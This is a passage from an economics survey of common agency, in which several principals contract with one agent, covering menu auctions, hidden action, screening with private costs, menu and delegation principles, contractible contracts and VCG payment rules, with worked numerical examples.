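The ten could easily have afforded X. If each bid 0.1 for X, the agent would earn 1 from every action. If it then broke the tie by choosing X, these bids would also be an equilibrium, and each of the ten would keep 0.9. The whole loss therefore comes from a failure to coordinate, which a single meeting of the ten could fix.

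The bad equilibrium also depends on the rivalry between the other two principals. If the one that wants Y bid nothing, the one that wants Z would cut its bid to 0.2, just enough to cover the agent's cost, and any of the ten could then get X for very little. The price of anarchy measures how bad an equilibrium can be, not how often principals end up there. An equilibrium that requires one principal to bid its full value for something it does not get may be rare in practice.

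### A loss from hidden action alone

The example for the price of stability has only one principal, so there is nobody to coordinate with. The example has two outcomes and can have any number of actions. With three actions, and with convenient values for the constants that Alon and colleagues leave open, the bad outcome is worth 3 to the principal and the good one is worth 103. The principal has to bid at least 3 for either outcome.

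| Action | Chance of the good outcome | Expected value | Agent's cost | Welfare | Most the principal can keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.01 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Middling | 0.1 | 13 | 8.2 | 4.8 | 0.89 |
| Hard | 1 | 103 | 97.4 | 5.6 | 0.89 |

The principal gets the easy action by bidding 3 for both outcomes. To get the middling action, it must add a bonus for the good outcome large enough to justify the extra effort. That effort raises the chance of the bonus by 0.09 and costs the agent 8.2, so the bonus has to be at least 91.1. The principal pays it one time in ten, or 9.11 on average, and its expected value rises by 9. The hard action needs a bonus of 99.1, paid every time, and raises expected value by 99 compared with the easy action. Either action leaves the principal 0.11 worse off than the easy one, so it buys the easy action in every equilibrium.

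If the principal could see the action, it would pay 97.4 for the hard one, on top of the 3, and keep 2.6. When effort is hidden, the bonus leaves the agent a profit of 1.71 on the hard action, which is more than the 1.6 the action adds to welfare.

Equilibrium welfare is thus 4 out of a possible 5.6, or 71%. Alon and colleagues show that with q actions the ratio is at most (q + 1)/(2q − 1). This bound is 0.8 for three actions and 0.58 for ten, and it approaches one half as q grows. They say they do not know whether one half is the worst case.

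A small change to their own example suggests that it is not. The guaranteed value of 3 adds the same amount to the welfare of every action, and the agent receives the minimum bid of 3 whatever it does. If both were removed, everyone would choose as before, but equilibrium welfare would be 1 out of a possible 2.6, or 38%. With q actions, the ratio would be below 1/(q − 1), which tends to zero as q grows. With one principal, the ratio cannot fall much further because, as Bhaskar and colleagues note, the highest possible welfare is at most q times what that principal can keep. Equilibrium welfare is therefore at least 1/q of the maximum. The guaranteed value does, however, allow the contracts that Alon and colleagues propose to solve the example without making anyone pay more than they gain.

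Most real arrangements involve both losses, and principals can lose more to hidden action when they don't share their results. In the separate-action setting of Bhaskar and colleagues, two identical principals who pool their results and pay jointly can together keep almost n times as much as they would separately, but never more than n times, where n is the number of actions. With many identical principals, the pooled results work like repeated samples of the agent's behaviour, and the principals can keep nearly all the welfare. A loss that each principal attributes entirely to hidden action may therefore be partly due to not sharing results.

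### When principals can pay for the action itself

If principals can see what the agent does, they can attach payments directly to its actions, and only the coordination problem remains. Bernheim and Whinston analysed this case in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (1986). Each principal names a non-negative payment for every action, and the agent takes the action for which the total payment minus the agent's cost is highest. The principals know one another's values. Bernheim and Whinston had in mind construction firms bidding for parts of a government project, and interest groups trying to sway an official.

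In the opening example, the agent is selling an object that has two parts. Principals A and B can each bid for either part or for both.

| What the principal gets | Value to A | Value to B | A's truthful offer | B's truthful offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Part 2 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Both parts | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The best allocation gives part 1 to A and part 2 to B, for a total value of 12. Bernheim and Whinston list six equilibria, and four of them lead to a different allocation. In one, both principals offer 7 for the whole object and nothing for either part alone. The seller gives everything to A, and the total value is 8. Neither principal can gain by bidding for one part, because the seller would want at least 7 for it while the other principal is offering 7 for the whole. In the other three bad equilibria, each principal gets the part that suits the other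 better, for a total of 10.

The seller has no reason to help the principals out of the worst of these, because it collects 7 there and only 3 if they make the offers in the table.

#### Truthful offers

The offers in the table are truthful, meaning that differences between a principal's offers match differences between its values, though the offers need not equal the values. After paying, A keeps 5 whatever it gets, and B always keeps 4. If an action is worth less to a principal than the amount it expects to keep, its truthful offer for that action is zero, since it may not charge the agent.

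Such offers lead to an efficient action for a simple reason. Suppose the agent chooses action s, and let k be the amount that a given principal then keeps. For any other action, the principal's truthful offer is at least its value for that action minus k. For s itself, it is exactly the value minus k. Now add up the offers and subtract the agent's cost:

- for s, the agent's profit equals the welfare of s minus the sum of all the k's;
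- for any other action, its profit is at least the welfare of that action minus the same sum.

Truthful offers, in Lefebvre and Martimort's summary, make the agent treat every principal's gains and losses as its own. The agent chose action s because no other action was more profitable, so no other action can have higher welfare.

Bernheim and Whinston give two reasons to expect truthful offers. First, a principal loses nothing by making one, because whatever the others offer, at least one of its best replies is truthful. Second, the principals may talk to each other. Suppose any group of them can agree to change its offers together, as long as no smaller group within it would then want to break the agreement. The equilibria in which no group would make such a change give the principals the same payoffs as the truthful equilibria. At least one truthful equilibrium always exists.

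This also answers the worry that principals with similar interests will free-ride on one another, as they do when they pay for a public good. In the example with twelve principals, the ten who want X bid nothing for it even though Z gives them nothing. If all ten made truthful offers of 1 each, the agent would choose X.

With two principals and an agent that has no costs, the truthful equilibrium also determines each party's payoff. Each principal keeps the best total minus the most that the other could get from any action, which is 12 − 7 = 5 for A and 12 − 8 = 4 for B. A principal gains nothing from caring more about an alternative that does not happen, but the greater conflict between the principals raises the agent's payment. If both parts together were worth 9 to A instead of 8, A would still keep 5, but B would keep only 3 and the seller would collect 4 instead of 3.

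#### Dividing the bill

With three or more principals, the division is often undetermined. Bernheim and Whinston give an example with three possible actions and an agent with no costs.

| Action | Value to principal 1 | Value to principal 2 | Value to principal 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| S2 | 16 | 13 | 0 | 29 |
| S3 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |

In every truthful equilibrium the agent takes S1, and principal 3 pays 9 and keeps 1. Principals 1 and 2 keep 17 between them, with at most 10 for either, so together they pay 3. Any split of the 3 is possible in a truthful equilibrium, and each would prefer that the other pay it.

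A small disagreement about the split can greatly reduce the total value. Suppose principals 1 and 2 each plan to keep 9 and make truthful offers accordingly. Each offers 1 for S1, which with principal 3's 9 comes to 11. Their offers for S2 are 7 and 4, which also total 11. But principal 3 offers 12 for S3, so the agent takes S3. Principals 1 and 2 get nothing, and the total value is 13 instead of 30, because their plans added up to 18 when only 17 was available. Alon and colleagues regard it as a long-standing weakness of first-price contracts that principals who cannot coordinate face something like a bargaining problem before they can reach an equilibrium.

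Worse equilibria remain possible. In the same example, principal 2 may offer 13 for S2, principal 3 may offer 13 for S3, and principal 1 may offer nothing. If the agent takes S2, principal 1 keeps 16 and the others keep nothing. No principal can gain by changing its offer alone, and principal 1 prefers this equilibrium to S1, which would give it at most 10. The other two could end it by jointly offering a little over 13 for S1, but only if they talk to each other. Bernheim and Whinston point out that bad equilibria can survive even when principals occasionally make mistakes or do not know one another's values.

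#### What changes when the action is hidden again

Hidden action can remove some of the bad equilibria. When the agent's action is visible, an offer for an action that the agent does not take costs nothing, so a principal can leave it at zero or set it carelessly. Lefebvre and Martimort observe that when the principals pay for uncertain results, every result can occur whatever the agent does, so every payment in an offer matters. In their lobbying model, offers are therefore truthful in every equilibrium if the policy-maker is risk-neutral and there are no limits on payments. With visible actions, one has to assume that offers are truthful.

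This depends on a principal being able to pay for slightly more effort. In Example A, effort has only two levels, and the worse equilibrium persists even when the agent is risk-neutral. Principals should therefore look for a coordination failure first in all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to install a system or hire a specialist.

### What happens in the laboratory

*Inefficient equilibria in lobbying* (Kirchsteiger and Prat, 2001) tests whether real principals make truthful offers. It compares truthful equilibria with a simpler kind, called natural equilibria, in which each principal offers money for at most one alternative. The offers of 7 for the whole object and the offers that leave principal 1 with 16 both have this form. The working-paper version, *Common Agency and Computational Complexity*, shows that a natural equilibrium always exists and takes much less computation to find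 than a truthful one.

The experiment used a common agency game in which the two kinds of equilibrium, natural and truthful, predict different alternatives. The outcome matched the natural prediction in 65% of the matches and the truthful one in less than 5%. In the rest, about three matches in ten, neither prediction was right. The result makes sense if people decide which alternative they want most and offer money for that one. A truthful offer requires them to put a price on every alternative, including those they hope to avoid.

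Ensthaler, Huck and Leutgeb (2020) report a more favourable result in *Games played through agents in the laboratory*. They tested a model by Andrea Prat and Aldo Rustichini in which several principals pay several agents for their actions. The model, which is the starting point for the VCG contracts discussed later, predicts an efficient outcome whenever principals do not randomise their offers. People played the principals and computers played the agents, so an agent's mistake or sense of fairness could not cause a bad outcome.

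The principals mostly reached the outcomes the theory predicts, but their offers differed systematically from the predicted ones. In the 2016 version of the study, offers in some treatments were below the equilibrium amounts. Ensthaler and colleagues explain the differences with quantal response equilibrium, a theory in which people choose better options more often than worse ones but do not always choose the best.

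The two experiments are compatible. Kirchsteiger and Prat picked a game in which simple bidding and truthful bidding lead to different outcomes, and simple bidding matched the results better. Ensthaler and colleagues found that principals can reach an efficient outcome even when their offers are not quite right. A designer should therefore be wary of a prediction that depends on principals bidding carefully on alternatives they do not expect to happen. In both experiments, principals paid for actions they could see, so the results are evidence about coordination and not about how principals cope with hidden effort.

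### American health insurers and weak incentives

It is much harder outside the laboratory to tell which equilibrium the principals are in, because nobody can observe the equilibria they did not choose. Frandsen, Powell and Rebitzer argue in *Sticking points* (2019) that American health care is stuck in a bad equilibrium. A doctor's practice or hospital usually treats patients of several insurers, and each insurer writes its own contract with the provider. If the provider invested in coordinating care, for instance by making sure specialists know what one another have prescribed, all the insurers would benefit.

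A sticking point is an equilibrium in which the insurers all offer weak incentives even though another equilibrium would be better for them. The two towns that both offered nothing for the filter were at a sticking point too. If the other insurers pay only for treatments as they occur, an insurer that wants the investment would have to cover the investment's full cost but would get only part of the benefit, so it too pays only for treatments.

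Frandsen and colleagues use their model to explain several otherwise puzzling features of the system, including the wide use of fee-for-service contracts, which pay for each treatment, and poor coordination of care. These features are real, but the model shows only that a sticking point would produce them. It doesn't measure how much of the problem a sticking point causes. Fee-for-service payment could persist for other reasons, such as the difficulty of measuring good coordination. That difficulty would cause a hidden-action loss, which a single insurer would suffer too.

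Researchers could tell the explanations apart by comparing providers that depend on a single insurer with similar providers that serve many. If sticking points are the cause, incentives should be stronger where one insurer dominates, since it would get most of the benefit of any investment it paid for. If the cause is the difficulty of measuring coordination, the number of insurers should make little difference.

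## Allowing for an agent with private knowledge of its costs

Every calculation so far assumes that the principals know the agent's costs. When only the agent knows them, it can profit from that knowledge, and the principals distort what they ask for as they try to limit that profit. The effect is easiest to see without hidden effort, so suppose for now that the principals can see the agent's action and pay for it directly.

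### One principal can simply ask

In Example B, the agent produces a quantity q that everyone can see. Each unit costs the agent θ, which is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 2. Only the agent knows θ. An extra unit is worth 10 − q to the principal. A principal that knew θ would ask for 10 − θ units and pay exactly what they cost, so an agent with the highest cost, 2, would make 8 units.

If a principal asked the agent for its cost per unit and paid that amount, the agent would always report 2. An agent whose true cost was 1 would make 8 units, collect 2 for each, and keep a profit of 8.

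Asking can still work if the principal allows for this. The principal can work out what an agent of each type would do and earn under any contract. It can then replace that contract with one that asks the agent for its type and assigns the work and pay that type would have had. Lying would only get the agent another type's terms, which it could have chosen under the original contract. So a principal loses nothing by considering only contracts that ask for the type and make the truth the agent's best answer. Economists call this the revelation principle.

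The best such contract must leave lower-cost agents a profit. An agent whose unit cost is a small amount d below its neighbour's can imitate the neighbour and earn d more on every unit the neighbour makes. Its profit is therefore the sum of these gains from the highest cost down to its own. If the principal asks for one more unit from agents whose costs lie in a band of width d around θ, it must pay an extra d to every agent with a lower cost.

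Write F(θ) for the probability that the cost is below θ and f(θ) for the density at θ. The extra unit is produced with probability f(θ)d, and the extra profit of d is due with probability F(θ). The principal should stop where the gain no longer covers both costs:

marginal value = θ + F(θ)/f(θ)

The last term allows for the agent's private knowledge of its cost. In Example B it is θ − 1, so the principal asks for 11 − 2θ units. An agent with a cost of 1 makes 9 units, as it would if its cost were known, but one with a cost of 2 makes 7 instead of 8. The principal forgoes the eighth unit because buying it would raise the profit of every agent with a lower cost.

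### Why type reports fail with several principals

Besides its own type, an agent with several principals knows what each has offered, which the others would like to know. Its choice among one principal's terms may depend on the other offers, and a contract based only on the agent's reported type cannot respond to them. Pavan and Calzolari (2010) use an example to show what can be missed by considering only such contracts, even when the agent's type is known.

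Two domestic firms lobby a policymaker who must choose between protection and free trade. Each firm offers a business plan, rather than money, for each policy. Each plan has a level of aggressiveness between 0 and 1, denoted a for the first firm and b for the second.

| Payoff to | Under protection | Under free trade |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | a(1 − b/2) − b | a(b − 1/2) − b − 1 |
| Firm 2 | b(a − 1/2) − a | b(1 − a/2) − a − 1 |
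| Policymaker | 1 + b(2a − 1) | 7/3 + a(b − 2) − b/2 |

(The published example has 10/3 in place of 7/3. With that number the policymaker would choose free trade in the last step below, and the example would not work.)

Suppose each firm offers a single plan. Under protection, firm 1 always gains by being more aggressive, and firm 2 does too once a is 1. Free trade cannot be an equilibrium, because firm 1 could always gain by winning the policymaker over to protection. The only equilibrium is protection with both firms choosing 1. Each firm gets −1/2 and the policymaker gets 2.

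Now let firm 2 offer the policymaker a choice of two plans. Under protection, the aggressive plan sets b = 1 and the mild plan sets b = 0. Under free trade, both set b = 1. The policymaker prefers the aggressive plan if a is above 1/2 and the mild one if a is below 1/2. At a = 1/2 the policymaker is indifferent and can pick the mild plan, which leaves firm 1 with 1/2. If firm 1 raised a above 1/2, the policymaker would switch to the aggressive plan and firm 1 would get less than zero. Firm 1 therefore offers only 1/2 under protection, while offering 1 under free trade. The policymaker chooses protection and gets 1 instead of 5/6. Firm 2 gets −1/2 as before and cannot do better.

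The firms' joint payoff rises from −1 to 0, and the policymaker is worse off. Contracts based on reported types cannot produce this outcome, because everyone already knows the policymaker's preferences and such a contract is therefore just a single plan. Firm 2 needs the policymaker's help to respond to firm 1's offer.

### Longer reports, or a menu

One answer is for each principal to ask the agent about the other principals' contracts as well as its type. But those contracts may themselves depend on what the agent says about this principal's contract, which leads to an infinite regress. Larry Epstein and Michael Peters proved in 1999 that there is a language rich enough to describe such contracts, and that with it the revelation principle holds again. Pavan and Calzolari call the result remarkable but note that the language is too complex for most applications.

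A simpler approach is the menu game, in which each principal offers a set of contracts and the agent picks one from each set. The menu theorem holds that any equilibrium outcome the principals could reach with more elaborate procedures is also an equilibrium outcome of the menu game. Martimort and Stole (2001), in *The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games*, call this the delegation principle. The main idea of the proof is to replace each procedure with a menu of the contracts it could have produced. The agent can still obtain the same contracts as before, and it can respond to a change in one principal's offer by choosing differently from another's menu.

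Conversely, an equilibrium in menus remains an equilibrium if the principals gain access to more complicated procedures, as Peters (2000) points out in *Negotiation and Take it or Leave it in Common Agency*. The theorem narrows the search for an equilibrium, but it doesn't determine which menus the principals will offer or what the agent will pick from them.

Pavan and Calzolari propose an approach in between, in which the agent reports its type and the contracts it is choosing with the other principals, but not the menus those contracts came from. In the lobbying example, firm 2 would ask the agent how aggressive firm 1 will be, and respond with b = 1 if the answer is above 1/2 and b = 0 otherwise. The reports avoid an infinite regress because, beyond the agent's type, they cover only what the agent chooses.

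These reports capture every equilibrium without randomisation in which the agent's choice from one menu depends only on its type and its choices elsewhere. They can miss equilibria in which an indifferent agent bases its choice on something that does not affect its payoff, such as an offer it has turned down. Pavan and Calzolari doubt that such behaviour matters much in practice. They show that it can be included by having the agent also name the principal that has departed from the expected offer, and they extend the approach further to cover randomised choices.

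#### When single offers are enough

The results in the earlier sections assumed that each principal makes a single offer, so they might not hold if principals can offer menus. Peters shows that when the principals know the agent's type, any equilibrium in single offers without randomisation remains an equilibrium when menus are allowed, although menus can add others.

Menus add no equilibria, again leaving randomisation aside, if the agent ranks each principal's options the same way whatever the other principals do, and each principal cares only about its own payment and the agent's action. Money paid for a visible action meets both conditions, so the analysis of menu auctions still holds. According to Pavan and Calzolari, the conditions typically fail when principals offer incentive schemes for hidden effort, because the value of one scheme to the agent depends on the effort that the others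 induce. The equilibria found for Example A therefore remain equilibria, but menus may add others.

### Several principals paying for one quantity

In *A complete characterization of equilibria in an intrinsic common agency screening game*, Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2018) work out what happens when n principals all pay for the same visible quantity and the agent must accept all their offers or none. Their example is a polluting utility that answers to an environmental agency, which wants less output, and a public-utility commission, which wants more.

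The quantity follows from three steps.

- As with hidden action, each principal can undo the others' offers, so it can choose the quantity for every type as if it were the only principal. Its gain from another unit is its own marginal value plus what the others pay at the margin. It sets this equal to θ + F/f, for the same reason that a single principal would.
- The agent produces until the total marginal payment from all the principals equals θ.
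- Subtracting one condition from the other shows that each principal's marginal payment is its own marginal value minus F/f.

Adding up these payments over the n principals gives:

total marginal value = θ + nF(θ)/f(θ)

Each principal deducts the full allowance for the agent's information advantage, although one deduction would be enough for all of them. *Menu Auctions and Influence Games with Private Information* (Martimort and Stole, 2015) describes this as a tragedy of the commons in which the agent's profit is the resource that all the principals overharvest.

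Suppose two principals equally share the marginal value of 10 − q in Example B. The agent with a cost of 2 now makes 6 units. At that quantity, another unit is worth 2 to each principal. Each deducts 1 and offers 1, so the two offers together just cover the agent's cost. The table also shows the averages over all types.

| | Units at cost 1 | Units at cost 1.5 | Units at cost 2 | Welfare | Agent's profit | Principals keep |
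|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost known | 9 | 8.5 | 8 | 36.17 | 0 | 36.17 |
| Hidden cost, one principal | 9 | 8 | 7 | 36 | 3.83 | 32.17 |
| Hidden cost, two principals | 9 | 7.5 | 6 | 35.5 | 3.5 | 32 |

Adding a second principal reduces welfare by 0.5, and the agent bears two-thirds of the loss. The principals cut the agent's profit, but they lose more from the lower output than they save. Each further principal reduces the output of the agent with a cost of 2 by another unit, so with eight principals that agent would produce nothing.

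The quantity depends only on the principals' total value, even if they want opposite things. If an extra unit is worth 12 − q to the utility commission and costs the environmental agency 2, the total is still 10 − q, so the firm with the highest costs still makes 6 units. At that point the commission values another unit at 6 but offers 5, and for the same reason the agency charges the firm 3 for a harm of 2.

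In this model, the extra loss arises only when the principals make separate offers and the agent has private knowledge of θ. Martimort and colleagues note that if the principals knew θ, separate offers could still be efficient, as in a menu auction.

#### Other equilibria, and a floor on output

The formula describes the equilibrium with smooth payments, which applied work generally uses. Martimort and colleagues show that there are infinitely many others. In every equilibrium, quantities follow the formula over any range of costs where different types choose different quantities. The equilibria differ only in that some quantities may be missing, because each principal charges the agent so much for them that no single principal would want to undo the others' charges.

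The principals can gain from this by refusing to pay for low quantities. In Example B with two principals, the best floor for them is 7.5 units. Agents with costs up to 1.5 produce what they did before, and all the others produce 7.5. The principals then keep 32.13 between them, which recovers three-quarters of what they lost by making separate offers. The agent's average profit also rises, to 3.81. A floor requires only modest coordination, since the principals have to agree on one number but not on how to share the payments.

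### When the agent may refuse some of the offers

A broker can usually turn down one client and keep another. An agent with this choice would refuse any offer that charged it money, so payments cannot fall below zero. Martimort and Stole's 2015 paper studies this case for principals who each gain or lose a constant amount per unit.

A principal that gains from output still deducts the allowance F/f from its marginal value. If the result is negative for some type of agent, the principal pays that type nothing and has no influence on it, and neither its marginal value nor its deduction counts toward the total.

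To see the difference, suppose the agent uses the output itself and values an extra unit at 8.8 − q. A large principal gains 0.8 per unit and a small one 0.4, so an extra unit is again worth 10 − q in total. For an agent with a cost of 1.5, the allowance is 0.5.

If the agent must accept both offers or neither, the large principal pays 0.3 for an extra unit and the small one charges 0.1 for it, even though the small one wants more output. The agent therefore receives a net 0.2 for an extra unit and makes 7.5 units. If the agent can refuse the small principal's offer, only the large principal's 0.3 applies, and the agent makes 7.6 units. Principals acting as one would deduct 0.5 only once from 1.2, leaving 0.7, and would get 8 units. When the agent's cost is below 1.4, both principals pay something for an extra unit, so being able to refuse one offer makes no difference.

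Output now depends on how the total value is divided among the principals. If each gained 0.6 per unit, each would pay 0.1 and output would be back at 7.5. Martimort and Stole show that a more unequal division never reduces output and raises it for some types, because a principal with a large stake stays active where several small ones would drop out. As a fixed total value is split equally among more and more principals, their combined influence approaches zero.

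The agent's freedom to accept some contracts and refuse others can matter less when it makes a separate product for each principal. *Non-Intrinsic Common Agency* (Scarpa and Calzolari, 1999) finds that, unless the products are very close substitutes, the conditions for the best contracts are the same as when the agent must accept all or none. The principals still suffer from competing with each other.

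### When each principal has its own menu

Adding up the principals' conditions works because the principals all pay for the same quantity. It does not help when each principal controls something different, such as the product it sells to a shared customer. *Decomposing Common Agency* instead splits the problem into one-principal problems. This two-step method works best when each principal cares only about its own terms and the agent's type.

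An analyst can find one principal's best menu by holding the other principals' menus fixed. For each option this principal might offer, the analyst works out the best payoff that each type of agent could get by combining it with something from the other menus. These payoffs contain everything the principal needs to know about its rivals, so the analyst can treat them as the agent's preferences and solve an ordinary one-principal problem, for which asking the agent for its type is enough. The best menu is then the list of options that the various types would receive. The analyst still has to find a set of menus in which each one is best for its principal given the others.

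The remaining step is to check for ties. With one principal, we can assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. With several, the agent may be indifferent between combinations that suit different principals, so for every type of agent, at least one of the agent's favourite combinations must give every principal the outcome in that principal's own solution.

#### A case where the ties cannot suit everyone

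The paper's counterexample is abstract, but its numbers fit a market in which two firms each sell a basic and a premium version of a product, and a customer takes one product from each firm. Casual users want one basic and one premium product, and do not care which firm supplies which. Heavy users want premium from both.

| Each firm's profit from selling | To a casual user | To a heavy user |
|---|---|---|
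| Basic | 5 | 0 |
| Premium | 0 | 10 |

Each firm would like to sell basic to casual users and premium to heavy users, but they cannot both succeed, because a casual user buys only one basic product. If its rival offers both versions, a firm seems able to reach its goal by offering both too, since a casual user is willing to buy basic from it and premium from the rival. Each firm assumes that the user will buy basic from it, so one of them must be wrong.

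Suppose 90% of customers are casual users, split evenly between the two possible combinations. Each firm then earns 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.25. A firm that withdrew its premium version would sell the basic version to every casual user and earn 4.5. If ties are broken in one firm's favour, the other gains even more by withdrawing its premium version. *Decomposing Common Agency* shows that no way of breaking the ties can sustain these menus when casual users make up more than four-fifths of customers. At 90%, there is an equilibrium in which both firms offer only the basic version and earn 4.5 each.

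Menus that pass the check are guaranteed to form an equilibrium, but menus that fail it can still form one. If half the customers are casual users and they split evenly, each firm earns 6.25 with both versions, compared with 5 from premium alone and 2.5 from basic alone. Neither firm wants to change, even though each earns less than it had calculated.

In many cases it succeeds automatically. If the agent is never indifferent between two combinations, there are no ties to break. If the agent's ranking of each principal's options doesn't depend on what it gets from the others, it can break ties separately for each principal. And if at most one principal offers a real choice, only that principal cares how the agent breaks ties.

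### Menu items that nobody picks

An option that no type of agent chooses can be removed without consequence when there is only one principal, but with several, the equilibrium may depend on it. Martimort and Stole's 2001 paper on the delegation principle has a small example with no private information. Each of two principals controls a decision that can be A, B or C. The entries are the payoffs to principal 1, principal 2 and the agent.

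| | Principal 2: A | Principal 2: B | Principal 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal 1: A | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 2 | −1, 5, 10 |
| Principal 1: B | 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Principal 1: C | 5, −1, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose both principals offer a choice between B and C. The agent takes B from each, and everyone gets 1. If principal 2 switched to A, the agent would take C from principal 1, because A and C together give it 10, and principal 2 would get −1. If principal 1's menu did not include C, principal 2 could switch to A and get 2, so the original outcome would no longer be an equilibrium. If the principals can make only single offers and do not randomise, the only equilibrium is for both to offer C, which gives everyone zero.

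Peters describes how a lender could use the same device. A borrower repays if its total debt is small but prefers to default if the debt is very large. A lender offers one loan and the option of a second at a much higher rate. The borrower wants the second loan only if a rival also lends to it, in which case it takes all three loans and defaults. The rival foresees this and doesn't lend, so the first lender keeps its monopoly profit.

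*Decomposing Common Agency* calls such items strategic shields. Its method builds menus only from options that some type receives, so it cannot find equilibria that depend on shields. When the agent is never indifferent, these are the only equilibria without randomised menus that the method misses. This omission matters less to an analyst who wants to find some equilibrium than to one who has to predict which equilibrium will occur.

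Unused items can also hurt the principals. *Contractual Externalities and Common Agency Equilibria* (Martimort and Stole, 2003) studies two retailers that buy the same product from one manufacturer and resell it in the same market. Suppose the retail price is 13 minus the total quantity Q, and the manufacturer's cost is Q + Q²/2. Retailers acting as one would sell 2 units each and earn 24 together. If each can offer the manufacturer only a single quantity and price, they sell 2.4 each and earn 23.04. If they offer whole price schedules, any quantity from 2.4 to 3 each can be an equilibrium, and at 3 they earn only 18. A schedule lets the manufacturer sell less to one retailer when the other buys more, so each retailer gains by taking sales from its rival, and both buy too much. An earlier version of the paper (Martimort and Stole, 2001) finds the opposite effect when products are cheaper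 to make together. Unused offers then soften competition, and the quantity sold may fall as far as the monopoly level.

The agent's private knowledge reduces this range of possibilities. When everyone knows the manufacturer's cost, a retailer can add any offers that the manufacturer will reject, because it will never have to honour them. When only the manufacturer knows its cost, it might accept such an offer at some cost levels, so the retailer has to set a payment knowing that it may have to pay it. In the 2003 paper, this shrinks the set of equilibrium quantities. In the earlier version, only one equilibrium remains as the range of possible costs grows without limit.

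## Writing payments that depend on every principal's bid

In the lobbying example, firm 2 could respond to firm 1's plan only by letting the policymaker choose between two plans. It would not have needed the policymaker's help if its contract could have depended directly on firm 1's offer. Economists call such a contract contractible. A price-matching guarantee is a familiar example, because the shop's price depends on its rivals' prices. *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems* (Szentes, 2015) gives an example from taxation, in which Pennsylvania exempts commuters from another state if that state exempts commuters from Pennsylvania.

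If payments depend on every principal's bid, a designer can make truthful bidding best for each principal and still get the agent to choose the action with the highest welfare. But contractible contracts can also be used in many other ways, some of them harmful.

### Contracts that refer to one another

In Szentes's main example, two firms with no production costs compete for one consumer who wants one unit. The consumer values one firm's product at 9 and the other's at 8.5, and each firm is equally likely to be the favourite. Prices are whole numbers. If the firms simply set prices, competition keeps prices at 2 or below.

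Now suppose each firm offers a contract that depends on its rival's. If the rival offers the matching contract, the firm charges 9 to a consumer who reports preferring its product and 10 to anyone else. If the rival offers any other contract, the firm charges nothing. Neither firm departs from this arrangement, because it would then be competing with a free product and could not earn anything. The consumer buys the favourite product for 9 and gains nothing from the purchase.

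Each contract has to identify the other, which in turn has to identify the first. Szentes solves this circularity by giving every text a code number and writing each contract as a template with blanks. Each template identifies the rival's contract as the text produced by taking the template with a certain code number and filling in its blanks. Once the firms write the two templates' code numbers in the blanks, each contract identifies the other exactly without containing a copy of it.

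Peters and Szentes (2012), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, had already used such codes to study players with private information. When no information is private, they obtain a folk theorem, a result that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Szentes proves a similar theorem for principals and agents. An outcome is possible if ordinary contracts, once in place, could lead the parties to it, and if every principal gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

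Szentes concludes that the law should forbid such contracts where each customer buys from only one seller, because they help sellers to collude. He cites a 1991 study by James Hess and Eitan Gerstner, who found that prices became coordinated after the supermarket chain Winn-Dixie promised to match its competitors' prices. However, most studies of promises to beat a competitor's price do not find that these promises weaken competition.

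A designer can avoid circular references, and remove much of this freedom, by fixing in advance how payments depend on the bids. The principals then submit only numbers, but the designer still has to find a rule that gives them no reason to submit false ones.

### Charging each principal for its effect on the others

In a second-price auction, the winner's bid does not affect the price the winner pays. Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions*, describe this auction as the simplest form of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (2026) describes the general version, in which participants report their values for every option, the organiser chooses the option with the highest total value, and each participant pays the amount by which its presence lowers the total value to the others.

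When two bidders offer 10 and 7 for a single item, the higher bidder wins and pays 7, which is what the item would have been worth to the other bidder had the winner not taken part. The loser pays nothing because its presence doesn't change who gets the item.

The VCG rule can also settle how principals split a payment when separate offers leave the split open. In the menu auction with three principals, S1 was worth 10 to each of them. Principal 3 paid 9 for it, and principals 1 and 2 had to agree on how to split another 3. Under the VCG rule, principal 3 still pays 9, because the other two would get 29 from S2 without principal 3 and get only 20 from S1. If either principal 1 or principal 2 were absent, S1 would still be the best choice for the remaining two, so neither pays anything, and the agent collects 9 instead of 12.

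### VCG contracts when the action is visible

The use of VCG payments in contracts grew out of a model in which the principals pay several agents for visible actions, the same model that Ensthaler and colleagues tested in the laboratory. *Games Played through Agents* (Prat and Rustichini, 2001) shows that this model may have no efficient equilibrium, whereas a menu auction, which has a single agent, always has an efficient equilibrium.

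Suppose a developer gains 10 if two officials both approve a project, and an opponent gains 6 if either refuses. Approval has the higher total value. But the opponent would pay up to 6 to win over either official, so the developer has to offer each official at least 6, for a total of 12, which is more than the project is worth to it. No equilibrium exists unless the parties randomise, and when they do, the project sometimes fails. Prat and Rustichini give a general test for such cases, which can be done by solving a linear program.

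In *Principal-agent VCG contracts*, Lavi and Shamash (2022) use the same model but let the payment to each agent depend on all the principals' offers. They find that an efficient equilibrium without randomisation then exists in strictly more cases than with ordinary contracts. However, for any given number of principals, the worst equilibrium without randomisation can still be as bad as with ordinary contracts. The model assumes that the principals know one another's values and that everyone can see what the agents do.

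### The game with hidden action and private values

Alon and colleagues return to a single agent whose action is hidden. Each principal's values are also private, although everyone knows the range they could lie in. Everyone knows the possible actions, their costs to the agent and the chance of each outcome. All the parties are risk-neutral. The game has four stages.

1. The principals simultaneously submit bids. A bid gives a value for every outcome and need not be honest.
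2. The agent sees the bids and chooses an action.
3. The action leads by chance to an outcome, which everyone sees.
4. Each principal pays an amount that depends on the outcome and on all the bids, according to a rule that everyone knew from the start.

Alon and colleagues suggest that an online labour market could run such a scheme, because it already sets the terms between a freelancer and several clients. a16z crypto's *Algorithmic contract theory and contractible contracts*, a summary of one of Lavi's talks, compares these arrangements to smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically.

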